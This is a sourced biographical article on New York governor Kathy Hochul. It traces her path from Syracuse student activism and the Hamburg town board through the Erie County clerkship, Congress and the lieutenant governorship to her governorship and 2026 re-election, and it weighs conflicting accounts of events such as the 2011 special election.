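# Kathy Hochul's career, from the Hamburg town board to Governor of New York

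## Education, congressional staff work and local office, 1976 to 2011

Kathy Hochul (born Kathleen Courtney in 1958) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has been the 57th governor of New York since August 24, 2021, when Andrew Cuomo resigned. She is the first woman to hold the office. She won a full term in 2022 and a second on November 3, 2026, when she easily defeated Bruce Blakeman, the Republican executive of Nassau County (Campbell, Wuthmann and Kim, 2026, *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman*). Before becoming governor, she sat on the town board of Hamburg, a suburb of Buffalo (1994 to 2007), worked as deputy clerk (2003 to 2007) and then clerk (2007 to 2011) of Erie County, represented a western New York district in Congress (2011 to 2013), and served as lieutenant governor, the state's second-highest office (2015 to 2021).

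A town board is the legislature of a New York town. Its supervisor and council members pass local laws, set the budget and decide zoning, so arguments over new stores and housing usually start there. A county clerk is an elected official who keeps the county's records, such as deeds and court papers. In Erie County, the clerk also runs the auto bureaus, which issue driver's licenses for the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

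New York also lets several parties nominate the same candidate. Each party has its own row on the ballot, called a ballot line, and a candidate's votes on all her lines are added together. A Democrat who also has the Conservative line can therefore win votes from people who would never vote on the Democratic line.

### Syracuse and law school

At 16, Hochul spent her lunch periods and study halls as an intern with the Erie County Democratic Committee, according to a 2026 profile in Newsday. In 1976 she entered Syracuse University, where she majored in political science, became vice president of the Student Association (the student government) and represented students before the board of trustees.

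Hochul's most successful campaign at Syracuse was a boycott of the university bookstore. Students thought the store was overpriced and wanted it to cash checks on weekends, when the banks were closed. They also resented having to leave their bags in unlocked cubbies by the door, because thieves stole from them. Hochul got a resolution passed and led pickets outside the store. In her *Commencement Address at Syracuse University* (2021), she said that the boycott lasted six months, that prices came down and that the store changed every policy the students had protested. In The NewsHouse's *Syracuse alum makes history as New York's first female governor* (2021), Frank Slazer, a former president of the Student Association, recalled smaller gains. He said the store cut prices on many items by perhaps five or seven percent, provided lockers and agreed to cash checks.

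Hochul and other students tried unsuccessfully to have the new football stadium named after Ernie Davis. Davis, a Syracuse running back, was the first Black player to win the Heisman Trophy and died of cancer before he could play professionally. The Carrier Corporation had given the university millions of dollars for the naming rights. Carrier's chairman also chaired the trustees, so Hochul went to his office and asked him to give the money but let the building carry Davis's name. He did not agree, and Slazer thought the university could not give way because it needed the gift to build the stadium. The field inside the stadium is now named after Davis, which Hochul thinks would not have happened without the students' campaign.

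She also pressed the trustees to sell the university's holdings in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. In the 2021 speech she told graduates that the trustees had sold them. They did so in November 1985, more than five years after she left, so her part in the campaign was early but not decisive.

Jim Naughton, who covered her for the student newspaper and later worked with her on the bookstore and the stadium, told The NewsHouse that she was "very much a workhorse" and had little interest in showing off. Robert McClure, who taught her introductory American government course, recalled in the Maxwell School's *At Maxwell, NY's 57th Governor Was 'All Competence and Hard Work'* (2021) that she read everything on a long syllabus. Both men spoke in the weeks around her swearing-in as governor, when people tend to share favorable memories.

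Hochul graduated in 1980 and went to law school at the Catholic University of America in Washington, almost certainly finishing in 1983. Some biographies date her law degree to 1984, but the school's own account (Catholic Law, 2021) gives 1983 and quotes two members of that year's class who remember her as a classmate, one of whom had known her since their first year in 1980.

### Capitol Hill and the childcare story

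Her first job was at a Washington law firm, but she found the work unsatisfying and soon left. She then worked for two New York Democrats in Congress. Accounts differ on the order, but those that give dates put Representative John LaFalce, whose district was in western New York, first. Roll Call's *Heard on the Hill* (2011) lists her as his legal counsel from 1984 to 1986 and quotes her as saying that she got her first experience of Capitol Hill in his office. She called him a mentor, and he stood with her on stage when she won her own seat in 2011. Legilist's *Kathleen C. Hochul* lists her as working for Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan from 1986 to 1988.

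Catholic Law also lists a job with the New York State Assembly. *Full Biography*, her official biography from her time in the House, adds a small consulting practice in Washington and work as in-house counsel to a homeland security company. Neither source gives dates for this work.

The Maxwell School's alumni magazine credits Hochul with an important part in drafting legislation on campaign finance, immigration and drug abuse. It does not separate her work for LaFalce from her work for Moynihan, and an alumni magazine is likely to overstate how much a junior aide shaped a bill.

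She left Moynihan's staff after the birth of her first child. She and her husband both worked for the government, and by her account they could not find childcare, "certainly not child care that we could afford" on their two salaries. She told this story in Brooklyn in January 2026, when she and the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced free care for two-year-olds (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2026). A post on a senator's staff had been her highest ambition, she said, and she had to "walk away from that dream job and become a full-time mom". The household was left with one income, and she did not know when her career would resume. She added that the baby now had a three-year-old of his own, and that childcare was still among a family's biggest expenses. Mamdani repeated the story as evidence that the issue was personal for her. It has since become her standard argument for the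 childcare spending of her governorship.

### The Hamburg Town Board

The family moved back to Hamburg in 1991, according to the *Kathleen Courtney Hochul timeline*. Hochul helped her mother start a flower shop and joined the local chamber of commerce. She also became a lobbyist for small business groups in the region, according to SNAC's *Hochul, Kathy, 1958-*.

Hochul was drawn into town politics when Walmart wanted to build a store about three miles from her home. She feared for the small shops in the village of Hamburg and began going to Town Board and Planning Board meetings, where she asked questions that the Planning Board's chairman could not answer. Walmart built the store, but the Democrats who ran the Town Board had noticed her, and at their suggestion she became involved in the local party. She then helped a recent college graduate, more than ten years her junior, win a seat on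 the board. Newsday describes this as the point at which she stopped holding back. She told the paper that she had never thought of running for anything herself because "I didn't have the confidence."

Councilman Patrick Hoak's seat became vacant when he was elected town supervisor. On January 3, 1994, the all-Democratic board appointed Hochul to fill it. That November she was elected to the seat on the Democratic and Conservative lines. The Conservative Party more often backs Republicans, so its line was valuable to a suburban Democrat. Voters re-elected her in 1998, 2002 and 2006.

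Hochul had objected to a Walmart at the first site, which backed onto houses. In office, she helped to court the company for a superstore in a run-down plaza a few miles away. James Shaw, later Hamburg's supervisor, told the Buffalo television station WGRZ that she insisted on a design with a more residential front.

Hochul became known beyond Hamburg for opposing tolls on the New York State Thruway, which runs past Buffalo. Commuters from the southern suburbs paid at a barrier in Lackawanna, between Hamburg and the city. In 1998 Hochul wrote to *The Buffalo News* against the tolls and helped launch a campaign to remove the barriers. Her *Full Biography*, published by her own congressional office, calls this her top achievement on the board. It says that she was the first elected official to take up the fight and that the newspaper nicknamed her the "Stop the Tolls Pioneer", and it claims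 that drivers in the region have saved millions of dollars since 2006. The Thruway belongs to a state authority and a town council member had no power over it, so her contribution was to start the pressure and keep it up.

The rest of her work on the board was ordinary town business. According to GSGP's *Governor Kathy Hochul*, she served as liaison to the local economic development agency, led a review of the town's codes, and pushed to convert an old waterworks on the Lake Erie shore into a visitors' center. She also tried to bring other women into politics. In 1998 she backed Crystal Peoples-Stokes, a Black Democrat from Buffalo who was running for Congress in a mostly white suburban area. Peoples-Stokes lost, but is now majority leader of the State Assembly and one of Hochul's allies there.

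### Deputy clerk and clerk

In May 2003 the Erie County clerk, David Swarts, made Hochul his deputy. She kept her Town Board seat while serving as deputy for almost four years. In January 2007 the new Democratic governor, Eliot Spitzer, chose Swarts as commissioner of the DMV. Spitzer then appointed Hochul to the vacant clerkship, and she left the Town Board on April 10, 2007 to take the job.

Driver's licenses were an issue for Hochul from the start. That June, the federal secretary of homeland security, Michael Chertoff, said in Buffalo that he would support letting people cross the Canadian border with a secure driver's license instead of a passport. Hochul promised to cooperate, but she wrote to Chertoff the next day that county taxpayers should not pay for a federal requirement (Scott, 2007). Erie County had nearly 650,000 licensed drivers. Her *Full Biography* credits her with shorter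 lines at the auto bureaus, lower fees and a profit for the county.

### The driver's license dispute of 2007

At the time, applicants for a New York driver's license had to provide a Social Security number or a letter from the Social Security Administration saying they were ineligible for one. Since 2001 the DMV had also required applicants without a number to show the immigration papers supporting that letter. In practice this excluded immigrants without legal status.

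On September 21, 2007, Spitzer announced that the DMV would drop the requirement. Applicants without a number would tick a box saying they were ineligible for one and prove their identity with a foreign passport and other documents. They would still have to live in New York, but the DMV would no longer ask about their immigration status. *Fiasco* (Padavan, 2007) is the fullest account of the change. Padavan, a Republican state senator, was among the plan's fiercest opponents, but his report describes the rules specifically and cites the DMV's own regulation. He also complained that Spitzer had consulted neither legislators nor the county clerks who would have to carry out the policy.

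The administration defended the plan mainly as a security measure. The Washington Times (2007) reported that police and state homeland security officials argued it would put more names into official databases and make threats easier to track and immigrants more willing to report crimes. Critics replied that clerks could not reliably check foreign documents and that a license would help people live in the country undetected. Supporters also expected insurance costs to fall. Hochul disagreed, saying that teenage drivers did more to raise premiums and that insurers had given no sign they would pass on any savings.

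Twenty county clerks said they would not implement the policy. Hochul and Wayne Jagow, her Republican counterpart in neighboring Niagara County, said they would because they were agents of the state and believed they had no choice. But they were also working with law enforcement on a plan under which applicants who were in the country illegally would face arrest and possible deportation. The source for this account is an October 2007 local news report preserved in Uncle Sam's Cabin's *New York State County Clerks Challenge Illegal Licensing Plan* (2007), a blog hostile to Spitzer. Newsday wrote in 2026 that Hochul had refused to enforce the policy. The 2007 account is the better guide because it is more detailed and WGRZ also recalled a vow to have applicants arrested. The difference hardly mattered to immigrants without papers, who were unlikely to risk deportation by applying for a license.

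Her stance put her in open conflict with the governor who had appointed her six months earlier and with Swarts, who was defending the plan as DMV commissioner. It was a safe position with voters, as Buckley (2007) noted that October that polls showed more than 70 percent of New Yorkers against the plan. A New York State Assembly news release listed Hochul among the plan's Democratic opponents, along with Kirsten Gillibrand, then a member of the House, and former New York City mayor Ed Koch.

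The State Senate passed a bill against the plan on October 22. By the end of the month Spitzer had proposed a modified version that still offered licenses to immigrants without legal status and did not satisfy his critics. On November 6 Hochul ran for the rest of Swarts's term and beat the Republican, Bill O'Loughlin, by 67 to 33 percent, while a Republican easily won the race for county executive the same night. *Hochul Elected County Clerk, Other Races of Note* (2007), from Buffalo's public broadcaster BTPM, called the license plan the key issue in the race. But both candidates opposed the plan, so it can hardly explain the size of her win. More likely, her stance kept O'Loughlin from using an unpopular Democratic governor against her. O'Loughlin was disappointed that his own opposition to the plan had not moved more voters.

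Spitzer withdrew the plan on November 14, before it took effect, and Hochul never had to act on her threat. She reversed her position in 2018, when she was Cuomo's lieutenant governor.

### The plate fee, re-election and the backlog

In 2010, Hochul opposed a second Democratic governor, Spitzer's successor David Paterson, over his plan to make every vehicle owner in the state buy new license plates. The plan was expected to raise $129 million, and her clerk's office would have had to collect payments. The state dropped it. When she ran for Congress the following year, she called herself an "independent Democrat" and cited her disputes with the two governors as examples.

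In November 2010 she won re-election as clerk with about 80 percent of the vote against the Republican Clifton Bergfeld. She had the backing of parties on both the left and the right, running on the Democratic, Conservative and Independence lines as well as that of Working Families, a party of labor unions and the left.

Her record as an administrator later came into question. Chris Jacobs, the Republican who won the clerkship after she left for Congress in June 2011, found a backlog of unopened mail in the office and said it contained $792,571 in uncashed checks. He took over only after an election to fill the vacancy, so the total may include checks that arrived after Hochul left.

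## Congress and the lieutenant governorship, 2011 to 2021

### The special election of May 2011

The seat that Hochul won in 2011 became vacant that February, when Representative Christopher Lee, a married Republican, resigned over a shirtless photograph he had sent to a woman he met online. His district, the 26th, covered suburbs of Buffalo and Rochester and the rural area between them. Republicans had held it for about four decades, and Lee had won by 48 points the previous fall. The district was one of only four in the state where John McCain beat Barack Obama in 2008.

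Parties in New York choose their candidates for special elections without a primary. The Democratic county chairs picked Hochul, who also ran on the Working Families line. The Republicans picked Jane Corwin, a wealthy member of the State Assembly, who also ran on the Conservative and Independence lines. Hochul had held both of those lines in her race for clerk the previous November. Hochul still lived in Hamburg, just outside the district, which became an issue but did not disqualify her.

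Jack Davis, a rich industrialist who opposed free trade agreements, made the election a three-way race. He had run for the seat as a Democrat in 2004, 2006 and 2008. This time he sought the Republican nomination. When local party officials turned him down, he collected enough signatures to run on a ballot line named after the Tea Party, the conservative movement against government spending.

On April 15 the House passed a budget by Paul Ryan, a Wisconsin Republican, that would have changed Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. People who joined from 2022 on would buy private insurance with a government subsidy, while anyone already 55 or older could stay in the existing program. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a typical 65-year-old in 2030 would pay 68 percent of their medical costs under the plan, compared with 25 or 30 percent under the existing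 program.

Corwin said she would have voted for the budget. Hochul made Medicare the center of her campaign and attacked Corwin over it in television advertisements. Newsday's *Medicare idea puts GOP seat upstate at risk* describes Corwin trying to adjust her position by suggesting she would change the plan if elected.

Siena Research Institute's *Corwin Leads Hochul & Davis in Tight Special Election* (2011) had Corwin five points ahead in late April. By the last week, Hochul led in both Siena's *Hochul Leads Corwin, 42% to 38% among Likely Voters* (2011) and a survey by the Democratic firm Public Policy Polling, reported in Jensen's *Hochul leads Corwin by 6*.

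| Poll or result | Hochul | Corwin | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siena, April 26–27 | 31% | 36% | 23% |
| Public Policy Polling, May 5–8 | 35% | 31% | 24% |
| Siena, May 18–20 | 42% | 38% | 12% |
| Public Policy Polling, May 21–22 | 42% | 36% | 13% |
| Result, May 24 | 47% | 42% | 9% |

### Medicare or a split vote?

Democrats credited the Medicare issue for the win, while Republicans blamed Davis for splitting their vote. Davis's 10,029 votes were nearly twice Hochul's margin of 5,526, so the Republicans could have been right. But if all his supporters had chosen between Hochul and Corwin, Corwin would have needed about 78 percent of them to win. In the final Public Policy Polling survey, Davis's supporters preferred, by 48 to 20 percent, a representative who would sit with the Republicans. That is about 71 percent of those with a preference, and Hochul would still have won narrowly if they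 had split that way. However, the survey reached only about 140 Davis supporters, so Corwin might have won.

FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, did a similar analysis of the unofficial count in *The New York 26th District Special Election*. It found that Corwin would have won with all of Davis's votes, but that Hochul would have won by 51 to 48 percent if those votes had split two to one for Corwin. The two-to-one ratio came from the Huffington Post (2011), which had compared Davis's support among Republicans and Democrats in the last polls.

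The shift in the polls is also hard to explain as Davis simply splitting the conservative vote. In the three weeks between Siena's two surveys, Davis lost 10 points among Democrats and 11 among both Republicans and independents, while Hochul gained 14 among Democrats and 18 among independents. Columbia Journalism Review's *A Medicare Referendum* had argued that Davis was keeping Hochul competitive by drawing conservatives away from Corwin. A week later the magazine withdrew part of that argument because Hochul had kept rising as Davis fell. Davis may have hurt Corwin more through his spending. He had spent $1.7 million by early May, and the attacks they then exchanged damaged both their reputations.

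The evidence that Medicare decided the race is suggestive but weaker than Democrats claimed. In the final Siena poll, 21 percent of likely voters called Medicare their most important issue, and 74 percent of those backed Hochul. But jobs and the deficit were statistically tied with it, and some of her supporters may have named Medicare because she talked about it so much. There were no exit polls. The April poll may be better evidence. In it, voters favored repealing Obama's health care law by 58 to 36 percent but also opposed cuts to Medicare. The issue gave Hochul a way to appeal to people who disliked her party's main health policy.

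Both explanations leave out Hochul's local advantage. She was the Erie County clerk, and she won the county's part of the district by 6,507 votes while losing the rest by 981. Corwin was also a poor candidate, as Republican insiders acknowledged in *Referendum on Medicare* (Khan and Walter, 2011). Medicare probably helped Hochul more than Davis did, but she might well have lost without her base in Erie County.

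Both sides ran misleading advertisements about the budget. Jackson (2011), in *Test Market for Spin*, an analysis for the fact-checking site FactCheck, faulted Democrats for saying the plan would "essentially end Medicare" while showing pictures of elderly people, who would have kept their coverage. Democrats also said the plan would add $8 trillion to the national debt over ten years, without mentioning that this was $4.5 trillion less than projected under Obama's budget. Corwin said in an advertisement that Hochul would cut Medicare and Social Security, but Hochul had said only that "everything should be on the table", including entitlements, defense spending and revenue. Jackson also objected to a Republican advertisement's portrayal of Davis as a puppet of Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader. The same advertisement showed Hochul praising Pelosi.

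### In the House

Hochul took the oath on June 1, 2011. In her first remarks, printed in the Congressional Record (2011), she promised to work "in the spirit of bipartisanship and cooperation" and thanked LaFalce, her former employer. She served on the Armed Services and Homeland Security committees. Republicans controlled the House throughout her 19 months there, which limited what a new Democrat could pass.

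ProPublica's *Bills Sponsored by Kathy Hochul (D-N.Y.)* lists 20 bills. One, the Clothe a Homeless Hero Act, directed the Transportation Security Administration to give clothing left at airport checkpoints to charities for homeless and needy veterans. Obama signed it on January 14, 2013, eleven days after her term ended. She also introduced a bill to help veterans get civilian certificates for skills they had used in the military.

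According to *More on Local Issues*, published by Rep. Kathy Hochul's office, a local farmer had mailed 18 pounds of paperwork to the Department of Labor to bring back the same guest workers she hired every year. Hochul raised the problem with the department, which began accepting applications electronically. She also joined the state's two senators in defending the Air National Guard unit at Niagara Falls. On the federal budget, she was open to lower spending on Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, but opposed the Republican plan to replace it with block grants to the states.

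In April 2012 she voted for the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), a bill to let companies and intelligence agencies exchange information about cyber threats. The Congressional Record (2012) lists her among the 248 members who supported it, with 168 opposed. Most Democrats voted against it, by 140 to 42, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 192*. The White House had threatened a veto the day before because, according to Benton Institute's *Seven co-sponsors of CISPA cybersecurity bill voted against it*, the bill had too few privacy protections and would not protect critical infrastructure such as power grids. The Senate did not pass the bill.

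### The gun lobby's endorsement

Hochul also broke with most Democrats on guns. In November 2011 she voted for the National Right-to-Carry Reciprocity Act, which would have let people licensed to carry a concealed handgun in one state do so in most others. Her vote was less unusual for an upstate Democrat than it later seemed. The roll call in *H.R. 822 (112th)* shows that three other upstate Democrats, Brian Higgins of Buffalo, Maurice Hinchey and William Owens, also voted for the bill.

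Hochul also broke with most Democrats in the vote on Attorney General Eric Holder. In an operation called Fast and Furious, federal agents had let guns pass to suspected traffickers, hoping to trace them, and had lost track of many. Holder refused to give House Republicans documents they wanted about the operation. On June 28, 2012, the House held him in criminal contempt by 255 to 67, the first time it had done so to a sitting cabinet member. More than 100 Democrats boycotted the vote, which they called a political stunt (Margasak, 2012, *House votes to hold attorney general in contempt*). Hochul was one of 17 Democrats who voted with the Republicans.

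The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's main gun rights lobby, had announced it would count the vote in its ratings of members. According to Brennan (2012), all 17 Democrats had received NRA money in the previous two election cycles, and Republicans were targeting their seats. David Wasserman of the Cook Political Report told Brennan that the vote was "a fairly low-cost way to demonstrate independence", because the resolution was going to pass anyway. His explanation fits Hochul's position in 2012 well, but it does not prove her motive.

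Hochul openly sought gun owners' support that year. She told a gun owners' group in Genesee County that she would side with them on any bill affecting the right to bear arms, according to The Batavian (2018). The NRA gave her an "A" rating and endorsed her in October. Its political fund donated $7,000 to her campaign and $1,000 to her Republican opponent's. Hochul said she was honored by the endorsement and that she had been "a staunch advocate for sportsmen" as county clerk. Bearing Arms' *New York's gun-grabbing governor really doesn't want to talk about her past* (2022) reprinted her statement a decade later.

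### Defeat in 2012 and M&T Bank

New York redrew its congressional districts before the 2012 election, and Hochul's, now the 27th, became more Republican. Her opponent was Chris Collins, who had been elected Erie County executive on the same night in 2007 that she was elected clerk. Hochul again campaigned on Medicare, accusing Collins of supporting a plan that would cost seniors $6,400 more. A commentator in The Batavian pointed out that FactCheck had already named that line of attack one of the "Whoppers of the Year" in 2011.

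In October, Siena Research Institute's *Collins v. Hochul* (2012) showed the candidates tied at 47 percent, although the district's voters preferred Mitt Romney for president. Collins won by 51 to 49 percent. Obama lost the district by about 12 points, so Hochul had attracted many Romney voters. Her conservative votes in Congress may have helped her win their support, but they later became a liability in Democratic primaries.

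After leaving Congress, she worked in government relations for M&T Bank, a large regional bank based in Buffalo. She held the job until Andrew Cuomo brought her back into politics in 2014.

### Cuomo's running mate

Cuomo was seeking a second term that year, and his lieutenant governor, Robert Duffy, a former mayor of Rochester, had decided not to run again. Hochul would keep a western New Yorker on the ticket. Cuomo needed help in the region, where he had lost Erie County in 2010 to Carl Paladino, a Republican from Buffalo. Hochul had also won votes from Republicans, and choosing her put a woman on the ticket while Cuomo was campaigning on women's rights.

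The qualities that made Hochul useful in November were a problem in the September primary. Her opponent was Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had coined the term "net neutrality" for the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. He ran alongside Zephyr Teachout, another law professor, who was challenging Cuomo from the left. New York holds separate primaries for the two offices, so Wu could have won even if Teachout lost, leaving Cuomo with a running mate who had campaigned against him.

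Wu and Teachout argued that Hochul was too conservative for the party. Teachout criticized her NRA rating and her opposition to driver's licenses for immigrants without legal status, according to a July 2014 report in OnTheIssues' *State of New York secondary Archives*. BTPM (2021) reported that Hochul presented her time in Congress in a campaign video as a defense of "core Democratic values" such as abortion rights, marriage equality and money for Medicaid. Both descriptions were partly true, but the video was selective, since Hochul had welcomed the NRA's support less than two years earlier.

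Hochul won the primary with about 60 percent of the vote to Wu's 40 percent. Wu did better than Teachout, who received about a third of the vote against Cuomo. The Cuomo ticket won the general election, and Hochul took office on January 1, 2015.

### What a lieutenant governor can do

The lieutenant governor of New York has little independent power. The lieutenant governor presides over the State Senate, can vote there only to break a tie, and takes over if the governor leaves office. The governor assigns any other duties.

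Hochul came close to using her tie-breaking vote on May 30, 2018. Democrats were trying to force a vote on the Reproductive Health Act, an abortion rights bill. One Republican senator was away on military duty, which left each side with 31 members in the chamber. When Hochul walked in, the Republicans ended business for the day. She called their conduct "reprehensible" and "cowardly".

She did most of her work outside Albany. Cuomo made her chair of the ten regional economic development councils, in which business leaders, academics and local officials drew up plans for their regions and competed for state money. As chair, she was in regular contact with mayors, employers and county officials across the state, although the governor and his agencies controlled the money.

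She also led a state task force on heroin and opioid addiction, which held eight public sessions to hear from experts and residents. In 2016, after the task force reported, Cuomo and the legislature enacted laws that limited most first opioid prescriptions for acute pain to seven days and made it easier to get insurance coverage for treatment. The task force had helped to prepare those laws. She also hosted or attended more than 25 events for "Enough is Enough", Cuomo's campaign against sexual assault on college campuses.

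Hochul made a practice of visiting all 62 of New York's counties every year. She had few decisions to make on these trips, but she got to know local officials whom a governor based in Albany and New York City might rarely meet.

### Licenses, guns and the 2018 primary

In 2018 Hochul supported a bill to give driver's licenses to immigrants without legal status, a policy she had fought as county clerk in 2007. She said that circumstances had changed. Her political circumstances had changed, since she now needed the votes of Democrats across the state, most of them far from Erie County. The bill became law in 2019. Michael Kearns, who by then held her old job as Erie County clerk, was one of the officials who sued to stop it.

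She had also reversed her position on guns. After a gunman killed 20 children at an elementary school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, Cuomo pushed through the SAFE Act, one of the strictest gun laws in the country. Hochul supported it as his running mate. In August 2018 she responded to news of the NRA's financial trouble with "good riddance!" When The Batavian asked her about this, she said she had consistently supported "common sense gun laws" and that the NRA had worked against her in 2014. Her statement did not mention that the NRA had endorsed her in 2012. She later campaigned around the state for a red flag law, which lets a judge order the removal of guns from someone considered dangerous. WXXI News' *Hochul's views on gun control have evolved* (2022) quotes her as saying she had been to "countless funerals" as lieutenant governor. Her experience in that office may well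 have affected her views, but she had changed her position on the SAFE Act before taking office.

Jumaane Williams, a left-wing member of the New York City Council, ran against Hochul in the 2018 primary. He said he would use the office to challenge Governor Cuomo, whereas Hochul offered a partnership with Cuomo. The actor Cynthia Nixon was running against Cuomo, and her campaign used Hochul's record against him, calling it hypocritical in a press release for Cuomo to attack the NRA while keeping a running mate it had once rated "A" (Cynthia for New York, 2018).

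Hochul won by 53.3 to 46.7 percent. Cuomo beat Nixon by about 30 points on the same day, which means that many of his supporters voted against his running mate. Cuomo and Hochul then won the general election with 59.6 percent of the vote.

### Distance from Cuomo

Hochul defended Cuomo's policies in public but was never one of his close advisers. Before the 2018 election, Democrats close to him reportedly encouraged her to run for her old seat in Congress instead of a second term as lieutenant governor, but she refused. According to later press accounts, his aides told her early in 2021 that he did not want her on the 2022 ticket.

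By then, several women had accused Cuomo of sexual harassment. Hochul called for an independent investigation, and when the attorney general's investigators reported in August that he had harassed 11 women, she said she believed the women. A week later he announced his resignation, and Hochul told reporters that she and Cuomo had not been close.

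## Governor: succession, two elections and main policies, 2021 to 2026

### Succession

On August 3, 2021, Attorney General Letitia James released her investigators' report on the harassment allegations against Cuomo. Hochul called the conduct it described "repulsive and unlawful". Cuomo denied the allegations and called the report politically motivated, but he was likely to be impeached, and on August 10 he announced that he would resign in two weeks. On August 12 Hochul confirmed that she would run for a full term in 2022. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore swore her in just after midnight on August 24. She was the first governor from outside New York City and its suburbs since Franklin Roosevelt, who left office in 1932.

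Hochul promised a more open administration than Cuomo's, said she would not tolerate sexual harassment, and pledged to replace most of his staff and department heads. Political analysts told Newsday that by replacing them she lost people who knew how Albany worked and could have warned her of trouble.

Her record on openness was mixed. In March 2022 she agreed to put $850 million of public money into a new stadium for the Buffalo Bills, at the time the largest taxpayer contribution to a National Football League stadium. She released the agreement four days before the state budget was due, which left legislators little time to examine it. Her husband's job as a senior executive at Delaware North, a Buffalo hospitality and casino company, also posed a possible conflict of interest. The company barred him from work involving the state, and her spokesman said she would keep the recusal process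 she had used as lieutenant governor.

In August 2021, Hochul made her first major appointment, choosing Brian Benjamin, a state senator, as lieutenant governor. On April 12, 2022, federal prosecutors charged him with bribery, fraud conspiracy and falsifying records over his alleged conduct as a senator. He pleaded not guilty but resigned the same day, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. Hochul replaced him with Antonio Delgado, a congressman from the Hudson Valley.

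### The 2022 election

Hochul won the Democratic primary in June 2022 with 67.6 percent of the vote. Jumaane Williams, who had come within seven points of her in the 2018 race for lieutenant governor, received 19.3 percent. Tom Suozzi, a centrist congressman from Long Island, received 13.1 percent.

The general election was much harder. Her Republican opponent, Lee Zeldin, another Long Island congressman, focused his campaign on crime, as BTPM reported on election night. Hochul campaigned on abortion rights, which the Supreme Court had left to the states that June, and on Zeldin's closeness to Donald Trump. She won by 3,140,415 votes to 2,762,581, or 53.1 to 46.7 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *New York gubernatorial election, 2022*. Democracy in Action, which takes its totals from the State Board of Elections, gives the same margin of 377,834 votes.

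The 2022 race for governor was the closest since George Pataki unseated Mario Cuomo, Andrew's father, in 1994. NY1's *How New Yorkers voted in the 2022 election for governor* (2022) noted that Hochul received about half a million fewer votes than Andrew Cuomo had in 2018, while the Republican vote grew. Low Democratic turnout therefore cannot fully explain the narrow margin. Crime gave Zeldin an issue that appealed beyond his party, and he carried both Long Island counties. Hochul had been governor for only 14 months and was still not well known in New York City. She was also running under a Democratic president, and the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections. That pattern had helped Cuomo in 2018, when Trump was in office.

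Republicans won several suburban House seats in New York on the same night. For the next four years, critics said Hochul had dragged down the Democratic ticket, according to *Four takeaways after Democrats’ big night in New York* (Wuthmann and Kim, 2026).

### Two defeats in the legislature

Hochul began her first full term with two defeats by legislators of her own party. The first was over Hector LaSalle, her nominee for chief judge of the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Unions, criminal justice groups and many Democratic officials objected to his rulings, particularly on labor and abortion. The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected him by 10 votes to 9. After a dispute over whether a committee could end the nomination by itself, the full Senate also rejected him. No governor had lost a Senate vote on a nominee for chief judge before. Hochul then nominated Rowan Wilson, a judge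 already on the court, and the Senate confirmed him in April 2023.

The second defeat was over housing. In January 2023 Hochul proposed building 800,000 new homes in ten years, under a plan that would have let the state override local zoning boards. Suburban officials fought the plan, and legislators left it out of the budget. She has since relied on incentives for towns that agree to build. She also negotiated a five-year, $25 billion program for affordable housing.

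### Childcare and the cost of living

Hochul's most expensive recent commitment on the cost of living is childcare. On January 8, 2026, she and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a plan to increase spending by $1.7 billion. It was to pay for:

- pre-kindergarten for every four-year-old in the state
- places for every three-year-old in New York City
- a new free program for two-year-olds in the city
- more childcare subsidies for families.

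The plan had political value for Hochul because Mamdani, a democratic socialist, had made free childcare a central promise of his 2025 campaign, and she needed his supporters. It also fit her long-standing account of leaving Moynihan's staff because she could not afford childcare. She has resisted the income tax increase on the wealthy that Mamdani's allies want, so the program depends on the state having enough other revenue.

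Other measures gave households smaller but more immediate benefits. The state provides free school meals, and in 2026 it mailed millions of energy rebate checks of up to $200. The checks arrived shortly before Election Day, according to *Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters* (Campbell, 2026).

### Crime and schools

A 2019 law, passed under Cuomo, had ended cash bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. Republicans blamed it for rising crime. Hochul kept the law but persuaded the legislature to give judges more discretion. The main change, in the 2023 budget, removed a requirement that judges in serious cases choose the least restrictive way of making sure a defendant returned to court. Many on the left opposed the change, while Republicans wanted to repeal the whole law.

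In March 2024 she coordinated with Mayor Eric Adams to send 750 National Guard soldiers into the New York City subway to help with random bag checks. She also proposed letting judges ban some offenders from the system. The soldiers were there largely to reassure passengers, since checking bags at some entrances could prevent only a small share of crime.

Hochul presents school phone restrictions as a way to protect children. The 2025 budget required public schools, starting that September, to keep students off internet-connected phones for the whole school day, including lunch and study periods. It included $13.5 million to help schools store the devices, and each school could choose how to store them.

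### Micron

Hochul's largest industrial project is a complex of memory chip factories that Micron plans to build near Syracuse. She and the company announced it in October 2022, a month before the election. Micron said it would invest up to $100 billion over more than 20 years and create about 9,000 jobs at the site. The state offered up to $5.5 billion in tax credits, which Micron earns as it invests and hires.

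If Micron receives the full amount, the state will pay about $600,000 for each job at the site. State officials defended the cost by also counting tens of thousands of jobs at suppliers, in construction and in the local economy. Those jobs are harder to verify, so the value of the deal depends heavily on whether other chip companies follow Micron to the region. The state tied the credits to investment and hiring, which limits its losses if Micron builds less than planned.

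### Congestion pricing

Congestion pricing is a toll on vehicles entering the busiest part of Manhattan. The legislature approved it in 2019 to reduce traffic and raise money for the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways, buses and commuter railroads. The toll for most cars was to be $15, starting on June 30, 2024.

Hochul had supported the toll, but in early June she halted it indefinitely. She said it would hurt households struggling with high prices and "suck the vitality out of this city" while it was still recovering from the pandemic. She also cited conversations with New Yorkers, including some at a Manhattan diner.

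The MTA had expected about $1 billion a year from the toll. It had already spent $500 million on equipment and was relying on the toll to finance $15 billion of projects. Hochul proposed replacing the money with a higher payroll tax on businesses in the city, but legislators refused to consider it. Michael Gianaris, the deputy leader of the Senate's Democrats, complained that she had given them less than 48 hours to find another source of money. State Senator Zellnor Myrie said it made no sense to propose a tax increase while claiming to worry about the cost of living.

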